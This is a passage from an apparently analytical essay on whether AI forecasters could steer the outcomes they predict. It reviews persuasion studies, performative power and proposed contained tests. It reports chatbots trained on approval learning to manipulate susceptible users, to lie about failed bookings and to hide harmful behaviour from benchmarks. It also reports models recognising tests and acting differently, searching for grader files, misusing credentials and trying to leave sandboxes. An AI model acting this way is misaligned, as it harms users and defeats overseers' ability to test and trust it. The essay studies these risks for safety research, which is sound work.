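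For one method in the 2025 experiments, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each of a chatbot's replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer who chose forecasts by their predicted effect on readers would be building a steerer in much the same way.

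The steady trend with model size favours the early view, because developers could measure it on weak models and extrapolate. The small model's result makes such extrapolation less safe, since one change in how developers select replies raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute did. That result fits the design view better, because what developers select a model for can matter more than its size.

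*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in two surveys with 10,417 people that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements.

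*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and received about eight hours' pay to prepare. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

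The AI's advantage in changing opinions came largely from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI held to human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Five to ten months later, the unrestricted AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

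These experiments paid people to engage with an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

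A predictor that quietly shaded its forecasts would more closely resemble the covert chatbot, because its readers, too, would have come for something other than an argument. The 1-point result therefore gives the early view some support, because current models seem to achieve little this way even when told to try, which leaves time for testing. But it doesn't show how a much stronger model would do.

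### Arguments, opinions and borrowed aims

These chatbots persuaded people by making many claims, which a predictor that publishes only a number can't do. "There is a 70% chance of a run" is one claim, while the unrestricted AI made 37. The persuasion results probably apply more to a forecaster that explains its figure at length, as a chatbot usually does when someone asks it what will happen.

Most of the experiments also measured opinions, whereas depositors make a bank fail by withdrawing their money. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland said they would switch their vote after talking to a chatbot. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned in the article that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

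*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured some actions. In the second, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 points. But the chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Of the eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

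The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. A forecast of a bank run could similarly prompt depositors who are already nervous to withdraw their money. An opinion survey might barely detect that effect, so a small shift in opinion isn't good evidence that a forecast is harmless. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, though, and people may be slower to move their savings.

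In nearly all these studies, the experimenter told the chatbot what to argue for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large effect for models given this instruction and no detectable effect for models that only gave information. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, a chatbot told only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the effect of a chatbot told to persuade. A likely explanation is that the facts about a conspiracy theory mostly count against it, while both sides of a political dispute can cite facts in their favor.

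An honest forecast may therefore influence people a great deal without being intended to. But a model that persuades when instructed to shows only that it can. No persuasion study tests whether a predictor trained for accuracy would have an incentive to use that ability. So someone who holds the late view can't take growing persuasiveness as a sign that steering is near, and someone who holds the design view can accept all these results and still expect a well-trained predictor not to steer.

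### What a number can do without an argument

A published forecast can also influence readers through their expectations of how other readers will react, which a private conversation can't do. To change your opinion of a policy, a chatbot has to convince you that the policy is good or bad. But if you read a forecast of a bank run and expect other depositors to take it seriously, you have a good reason to withdraw your money before they do, even if you think the forecast is worthless.

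The random forecasts in Arifovic and Jiang's laboratory bank runs worked this way, with no evidence or argument behind them. A persuasion score treats each reader separately, so it would have missed the forecasts' effect.

Outside the laboratory, such effects are hard to recognise. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that change their outcomes, gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. As with Merton's bank, the forecast looks accurate whether or not it caused the outcome. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital. This leads to extra care that prevents the return, so the forecast looks wrong.

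Elections raise the same difficulty. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the Democrats won the 2026 US midterm elections in a landslide, as many polls had predicted. That result would fit polls that merely recorded how people meant to vote, but also polls that discouraged some Republicans from voting. To learn whether forecasts change turnout, researchers would have to show different forecasts to randomly chosen voters and check who voted.

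### Measuring the power to move people

A more direct measure exists. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to know how much power a digital platform has over the people who use it, without first having to define its market. They compare what each person does as things stand with what that person would do if the firm changed its algorithm. Write z(u) for person u's present behaviour and zₐ(u) for the same person's behaviour after the firm takes some action a. *Performative power* is then

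P = maxₐ of the average, over all people u, of E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))],

where dist measures how different the two behaviours are and E averages over chance. The firm's power is the average change it could cause with its most effective action.

In the newspaper and bank example, an action is a printed forecast, and the distance is 1 if a depositor acts differently because of it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast of 10% would change what 3% of depositors do, a forecast of 90% would change what 15% do, and no other forecast would affect more than 15%. The newspaper's power over depositors is then 15%. Because power is defined as the largest effect any forecast could have, an experiment with a single forecast gives a lower limit on it.

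Performative power counts everyone who behaves differently because of a forecast, even if their changes cancel out, so it differs from the influence slope. Suppose 2,000 people plan to vote, 1,040 of them for the favourite. A newspaper forecasts a certain win, and in response 40 of the favourite's supporters and 30 opponents stay at home. The forecast has changed what 3.5% of voters do, but the favourite still wins by 1,000 votes to 930. If the race had stood at 1,003 to 997, the same absences would have made the opponent win by 967 to 963. How much a given amount of performative power matters therefore depends on how close the event already is to going the other way.

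Hardt and colleagues prove that a predictor's gain from steering, compared with ordinary learning from existing data, can't exceed a limit that shrinks as performative power shrinks. Suppose forecasts of a single event are scored by the Brier penalty, and no forecast can move the event's probability by more than d from its present value. Steering can then lower the expected penalty by at most 2d. If a newspaper could move the chance of a run by no more than one percentage point, its AI could gain at most 0.02 by steering.

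Anyone can apply this check without looking inside the predictor. It can rule out a large incentive to steer when forecasts have little power to move the outcome, but it can't establish that such an incentive exists. In the light game with a correct forecast of 60% and a slope of 0.2, for example, forecasts can move the light's probability by up to 12 points, so the limit is 0.24, but the best possible steerer gains only 0.0007.

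The first field estimates came from existing research on online search. Hardt and colleagues cite a finding that a higher position brought an advertisement 21% more clicks, and they treat that figure as a lower limit on a platform's power over its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later approach in which a browser extension randomly rearranges people's search results and records what they click. An investigator can then scale the result down to account for the relevant web traffic that doesn't pass through Google. These studies measure how an algorithm's ranking affects clicks, which comes much closer than an opinion survey to measuring how a prediction affects behaviour.

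The definition also explains why persuasion studies can't replace a test of forecasts. The 21-point effect of one open conversation is a lower limit on a chatbot's power over opinion. A predictor allowed only to print a number has far fewer actions available, so its power can't be greater than that of the same system free to say anything, and could be much smaller. The 21-point effect therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the predictor's power.

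Competition can also limit a forecaster's influence. In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly can have considerable power over its users, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with none. Any one forecaster would find it hard to steer readers who compare several independent forecasts of the same bank run. Those readers would lose most of that protection if all the newspapers got their forecasts from the same model.

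### Persuasiveness, trust, readers and room to act

For decisions that people make separately, a simple product can stand for a forecaster's influence:

decisions changed = readers × persuasiveness × trust × room to act.

Here persuasiveness is the share of readers who would change their plans if they took the forecast at face value, and trust is the share of that effect that remains given their doubts about the source. Room to act is the share of people with changed plans who can carry them out. The figures below are invented, but the two for persuasiveness match the open and covert effects in the eight-week experiment.

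| | Brilliant forecaster in a laboratory | Modest forecaster in a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Persuasiveness | 21% | 1% |
| Trust | 90% | 50% |
| Room to act | 10% | 20% |
| Decisions changed | 19 | 5,000 |

The modest forecaster changes more than 250 times as many decisions, although it is worse at persuading people and fewer of them trust it.

Trust depends on more than whether people know that a machine is speaking. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, researchers showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans and told some of them that an AI was the author. More than 90% of those who were told believed it, but the arguments changed their views about as much as everyone else's. Accusations of bias reduce persuasion more than these labels do. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against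 their party before they discussed an economic misconception with it, and the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Trust matters less in a bank run, where a depositor who doubts a forecast may still fear what other depositors will do.

Getting readers is the hardest part. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages and got about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. Even if each of those conversations had the 21-point effect, the firm would have changed about 7,350 answers, or one for every 400 texts. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, including the cost of reaching voters, chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand.

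Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues for this reason that attention will limit AI persuasion more than any lack of skill. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, saying that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. The midterms fit that claim but are weak evidence for it. AI-generated advertisements costing more than $187 million, mostly sponsored by Republicans, came before a Democratic landslide, but nobody knows what the result would have been without them. Many of them also showed scenes too absurd to believe, and an advertisement can't reply to people as a chatbot can.

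An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how much room to act matters. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an invented farming programme. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the coin toss split the agents evenly, analysts were on average about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

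The agent had much less effect on whether the analysts finally recommended expanding the programme. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it, a difference of 18 points. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the analysts having their own results by then and a set threshold to compare them with, which left less to judgment. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' positions, so everyday influence may be weaker. Still, the experiment used an existing model and a harmless task, which supports the early view because it shows that developers can study how AI advice sways experts without waiting for a superhuman persuader.

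The product of persuasive effect and number of readers is most relevant to the late view's assumption that predictors gain skill and influence together. On the 2025 trend, a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 3.2 points to an effect of around 10, raising the product by about a third. Ten times as many readers would raise it tenfold. Developers can therefore keep a highly skilled predictor weak by giving it few readers, and can test it while it is still weak.

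The same arithmetic suggests caution about the early view, because a predictor of modest skill may become strong without any new training. Its influence on a particular bank depends on the share of depositors who see the forecast. If withdrawals respond in proportion, raising that share from 10% to 100% could raise the influence slope from 0.045 to 0.45. In the light game with one correct answer, the best-scoring forecast jumps to 100% at a slope near 0.44. A steerer that had looked honest with few readers would then suddenly have a strong reason to exaggerate.

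### Who reads AI forecasts in 2026

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 comparison with human experts, and some of them ask about politics. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the survey asked. 65% of Americans also said they at least sometimes saw AI-generated summaries in search results. These figures cover information of any kind, so fewer people must have read an AI's forecast of who would win. Traders also use AI forecasts to bet on prediction markets, where the public sees the price but not the forecast behind it.

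A chatbot also gives different readers different answers. The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask it the same election questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, and the difference between answers grew by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

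Private answers like these are poorly suited to starting a bank run, because no depositor knows what the others have read. A search engine could change that by showing one AI forecast at the top of every search about the bank. Each depositor would then see the same figure and could assume that the others had seen it too. The developers might have tested the model behind that forecast on only a few hundred paid readers.

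## Whether steering becomes visible before it becomes dangerous

A test on a few hundred paid readers gives an early warning only if steering shows up in it before the predictor can do real harm. Suppose developers build a series of predictors, each more capable than the last. The series may pass three thresholds:

- the *visibility threshold*, where steering first shows in a contained test, meaning one that limits what the forecasts can affect;
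- the *danger threshold*, where a failed test could harm people outside it;
- the *recognition threshold*, where a predictor can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently as a result.

The early view is right only if steering becomes visible well before it becomes dangerous and well before the predictor can recognize tests, because developers need time to find the cause and correct it. If steering becomes dangerous before it is visible, the test that reveals it may also do serious harm, such as ruining a bank. If the predictor can recognize tests before its steering is visible, the tests find nothing, and a newspaper publishes forecasts from a predictor that steers.

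These thresholds are levels of capability, not dates. Small models from 2024 are still available, so an experimenter can test one for steering today even though much stronger models exist.

### What containment protects and what it costs

Experimenters have three main ways to raise the danger threshold without changing the predictor, and each makes the test less like real use.

| Limit on the test | Why a failure does little harm | Cost in realism |
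|---|---|---|
| Few readers | Only a handful of people can act on the forecast | Steering that relies on the expectations of a large public may not appear |
| Trivial questions | Nobody outside the test cares whether a light comes on | The predictor may treat banks differently from lights |
| Simulated outcomes | No real event changes | The predictor meets the simulation's responses, not people's |

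These limits work only if forecasts are the system's sole means of affecting the world. Many forecasting systems now search the web and use other tools, so they are agents as well as predictors. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), says that the company's audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. A forecasting agent that did such things could cause harm during a test even if nobody read its forecasts. Taking away its tools would prevent this, but the experimenter would then be testing a different system from the one people will use.

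Containment also makes a test easier to recognise. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. One remedy is to build tests from real material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to estimate how an unreleased model will behave. This doesn't help much with steering, because the people in those conversations never read the new model's replies. Its influence slope is therefore zero, and even a perfect steerer would forecast honestly.

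A strategy game might be a better compromise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a clone of the game Civilization, to study AI forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward as often as they like. If they changed only the forecast shown to the players, they could measure the response function directly, in a world far more complex than a light that goes on and off.

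### How early steering has shown

Krueger and colleagues and Hudson both found that very small networks can learn to misreport, so steering can become visible even in simple learners if their training rewards it. The nearest evidence for language models comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users.

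The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has 8 billion parameters and had already gone through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user might. Training then reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. Within a few rounds, Llama was encouraging users to gamble, steal or take drugs if that was what they wanted to hear. Problem behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

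When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to identify them from notes about their character and treated everyone else properly. In a harder version, these susceptible users opened the conversation exactly as other users did, so the chatbot had to find out which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

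One of the tasks comes close to outcome steering. A user asked whether to try something risky, such as online bingo, and then either did it or didn't. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because this made users more likely to go ahead, which raised its reward.

But the chatbot was rewarded for approval, not accuracy, which probably makes influence easier to learn. A rating depends directly on what the chatbot writes, whereas a forecaster's score also depends on chance, which can hide a small gain from steering for thousands of rounds. A language model might therefore need more training, but not more capability, to learn steering when it is rewarded for accuracy. The simulation also made influence unusually rewarding, since risky choices turned out to be pleasant. Williams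 and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

Testers can also miss steering. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in these chatbots, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. The same could happen in the light game. Suppose a steerer forecasts 0% in the 2% of games where readers follow it and the correct 30% in the others. Its average forecast is 29.4%, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will probably miss the steering.

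Developers who remove the first steering they find could be left with a subtler kind that is harder to see. In another task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

Later work found that models pay similar attention to whatever grades them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has observed models under test searching for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoning about what the grader will reward. Bengio and colleagues cite 2026 research on how flattering chatbots can harm psychologically vulnerable users by endorsing dangerous beliefs. None of this work rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts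 that people acted on.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions, which journalists reported in 2023, occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that the training was responsible. If it was, an experiment on a small model could have given a warning, but nobody published one until after the harm had occurred.

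### How accurate AI forecasters have become

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on short-term questions. This matters for the danger threshold because accurate forecasts attract readers who act on them. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table shows the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

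| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, so the two teams drew level sooner than that projection suggested.

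Other comparisons mostly agree. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, but it sells superforecasters' predictions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

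*The copier line* objects that an AI may have less influence than its accuracy suggests if it mostly repeats a market price, because its readers learn little they couldn't already see. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, and none of the 527 entrants demonstrably beat it.

Steering also requires estimating how an outcome would change with the published figure, a kind of conditional forecast that these rankings don't measure. Astral Codex Ten reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought that AIs were still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions.

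Forecasters may therefore win the public's trust before they can steer well. AI forecasts already appear in public beside those of experts, for example in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). If developers only publish forecasts and watch for steering, the first predictor able to steer may already have influential readers. Only a contained test run before then would give developers a margin of safety.

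### Training on questions with known answers

Published training methods mostly use questions that have already resolved, so the forecasts can't affect the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that a model trained on resolved questions with a strictly proper score does best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. The proof treats outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't show what the model will do once people read its forecasts.

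Some rewards would become riskier if developers used them on published forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 generated questions and 2,000 from Metaculus. The Brier score alone did little to encourage attempts at hard open-ended questions, so the training also rewarded correct answers.

Suppose such a reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If a model could raise the chance of its answer coming true from 50% to 90%, and stated its confidence honestly each time, its expected penalty would fall by 0.16 and it would gain 0.4 points from being right more often. Steering would therefore raise its expected reward by 0.56, three and a half times as much as under the Brier score alone.

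Researchers have also begun to train models on questions about future events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model about 500 questions each evening, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall within a certain range. It looks up the answers the following evening and uses them to update the model. Three open models became more accurate over successive rounds.

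The training works even if nobody reads these forecasts, but the method doesn't prevent a company from selling them. The system scores several forecasts of each question against the same outcome, so steering that outcome would bring little reward if training compared only those forecasts. Steering could still help a version of the model get selected if developers also chose between versions by their public track records.

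### Whether predictors recognise tests

Even small models carry some information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and argued that this awareness grows steadily with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such simple rule within model families, so experimenters can't assume that the smaller of two related models is less aware.

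A model passes the recognition threshold only if this information changes what it does, and the change may not make it look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. According to figures in Infobae, the models said in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones, yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

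The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it what the test measured made a large one.

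A language model that recognizes a steering test could produce either a false alarm or a false pass. A model that takes the light game for a test of honesty may forecast 30%, and one that takes it for a test of scoring may forecast 0%. Neither forecast shows what the model would do for a newspaper.

The strongest models give the most cause for concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The documentation gave little detail on how the behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model because it so often said it was in a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in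 AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

The strongest language models already change some of their behaviour when they recognise a test, so a null result from them in a steering game would be hard to interpret. Experimenters would learn more from small models that rarely act on such recognition, or from predictors trained only on a table of bank records.

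### Sudden or gradual onset

The order of the thresholds helps developers only if they are far enough apart, and there may be no gap between them if a skill appears suddenly. Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of measure can create such jumps. If a test counts an answer as correct only when every part is right, the score can jump while accuracy on each part improves smoothly.

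A steering test can create a jump in a similar way. In the game with a correct forecast of 60%, the best-scoring forecast barely moves at low influence slopes and then rises quickly. Suppose the true slope is 0.4, and a series of score-seekers underestimates it by steadily smaller amounts. Their forecasts will hardly change until the last few predictors, but an experimenter who also asks each one how readers would respond will see the slope estimates improve from the start.

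However, harm can rise suddenly even when a predictor's measured skill improves smoothly. A bank either survives or fails, and a failure hurts depositors just as much if the predictor's estimates improved gradually.

Recent evidence on the skills that steering needs is mixed. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually, not to appear suddenly at some level of intelligence. The changes in Metaculus scores look more abrupt. The AI team fell further behind during the first half of 2025 but had almost caught up by the following spring, an improvement that could not have been predicted from the earlier results. However, the questions and the competing AIs changed between periods, so the trend is hard to interpret.

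Whether models' recognition of tests appears to improve suddenly or gradually depends on the measure. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but lowered Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On Anthropic's internal measure, the closely related Mythos models rose from 35% to 43% between the same two versions, a much smaller change.

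A developer therefore can't count on several generations of warning between a predictor that ignores tests and one that responds to them. Measuring the component skills separately would help, because those measurements may change before the behaviour does.

### How the order depends on training

The thresholds could come in a different order for each training method, mainly because training affects how soon steering shows.

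| What training uses | When steering would show in a contained test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ratings that published outputs can influence | Early, even in small models | Experiments on small networks, and on language models rewarded for approval |
| A fixed record of resolved questions | Unknown | Arguments about how models generalise |
| Consequence-invariant training | Never, if it works as intended | A proof that depends on quantities nobody has measured |

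The view that steering becomes visible before it becomes dangerous is best supported where training rewards influence. A model with 2 billion parameters learned harmful ways of winning approval, while the clearest cases of models changing their behaviour because of a test involve systems near the frontier in 2026. Contained experiments on models that small carry little risk. When training rewards influence, steering therefore probably becomes visible before it is dangerous and before models recognise tests, provided that testers look at the readers and questions where steering would increase the reward. It is still a guess that rewarding accuracy has the same effect as rewarding approval, only more slowly.

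For predictors trained on a fixed record, whether steering would become visible before it becomes dangerous is almost entirely a guess, and there is some reason to expect that it would not. With no practice at steering, such a predictor would have to work out from general knowledge that people read its forecasts and act on them. Knowledge of AI systems and how people use them also helps a model recognise a test. The predictor may therefore become able to steer and to recognise tests at about the same time, leaving little opportunity to observe steering before it can recognise the test. Even then, a myopic predictor that recognised the test would have no reason to hold back.

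If consequence-invariant training removed the incentive to steer at every level of capability, it would not matter whether steering becomes visible before it becomes dangerous. It would matter again if developers later trained such a predictor on approval ratings or chose between versions of it by their public track records.

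## Experiments that would tell the views apart

Nobody knows whether steering by a predictor trained only on past records would become visible before it became dangerous. Five studies could resolve much of this uncertainty. The first four use games with no real stakes, and the fifth uses forecasts that a developer already publishes. Nobody appears to have run any of them in full, though researchers in other fields have done work closely resembling some of them.

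### Forecasting the next model's result in writing

The late and early views disagree most directly about extrapolation. To test it, researchers would train predictors of increasing size and have each one play the two-answer game, in which a light usually stays off after a low forecast and usually comes on after a high one. They would explain the rules to every predictor, because otherwise it might give the first self-fulfilling answer it found. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says this is likely when a predictor isn't aware of more than one such answer.

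The researchers vary which answer is easier to predict and calculate a steering score, which is the share of high forecasts when the high answer is easier minus the share when the low answer is easier. A predictor that always gives low forecasts scores 0, and a perfect steerer scores 1. Before testing each new size of predictor, the researchers record the score they expect in a public registry. The table gives two sets of invented results.

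| Parameters | Score if steering appears gradually | Score if it appears suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 billion | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 20 billion | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 70 billion | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In the gradual case, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first four sizes gives about 0.56 for the fifth, which is nearly right. In the sudden case, extrapolation gives a score near zero, which is badly wrong. Holders of the early view expect something like the gradual column, and holders of the late view expect something like the sudden one. On the design view, the result depends on the training method, and consequence-invariant training should keep the score at zero for every size.

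A correct written forecast supports the early view only if it predicted change. In the sudden column, a forecast of "still about zero" would have been right three times in a row, and someone who held the late view would have made the same forecast.

Written forecasts of this kind have worked for skills. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to the performance of weaker language models, registered its predictions in May 2024, and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well, even on tasks where researchers had reported sudden jumps. But steering is a tendency rather than a skill, and a single behaviour may be harder to forecast than an average. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work that could predict a model's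 overall benchmark performance but not its performance on individual tasks.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a protocol for measuring how hard it is to correct unwanted behaviour as models grow. It uses at least five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, all trained with the same recipe, and excludes models too weak to understand the task. Canale also proves that results from small models can understate later growth when a problem has several causes. Suppose one cause adds 100√N to the effort of correcting a model of size N, and another adds N√N. The second cause accounts for 1% of the effort at size 1, half at size 100 and 99% at size 10,000. Steering could also have a fast-growing cause that is easy to miss in small models, so researchers should report the change between the two largest models alongside the overall trend.

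The models must also be close enough in scale to the target model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found its forecasts reliable only when the largest model used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target's training compute. Different model families may show opposite trends. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the larger of two gpt-oss models became unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, only 1.2% of cases got worse with size and 16.2% improved.

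To make the test fair, people who hold each view could write their own forecasts. A registered pilot, *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, was designed to collect predictions from at least 80 academics, researchers and practitioners, with each person covering up to three studies. Even a long run of correct forecasts would not settle what happens with the next larger predictor.

### Raising the readers' response

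A predictor may pass a test because it had too little to gain. In the second study, researchers would freeze one predictor, so that its skill can't change, and vary only how closely readers follow it. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) provides a suitable formula. If an event has probability q without a forecast, publishing p changes the probability to

αp + (1 − α)q,

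where α runs from 0 to 1. With q at 60%, this is the earlier game with one correct answer, and α is the influence slope. As before, the correct forecast stays at 60% while the best-scoring one rises with α, reaching 80% when α is 0.4.

The researchers would tell the predictor the value of α and record its forecast. In separate questions, they would ask it what the light would do after someone else's forecast, and which forecast would score best.

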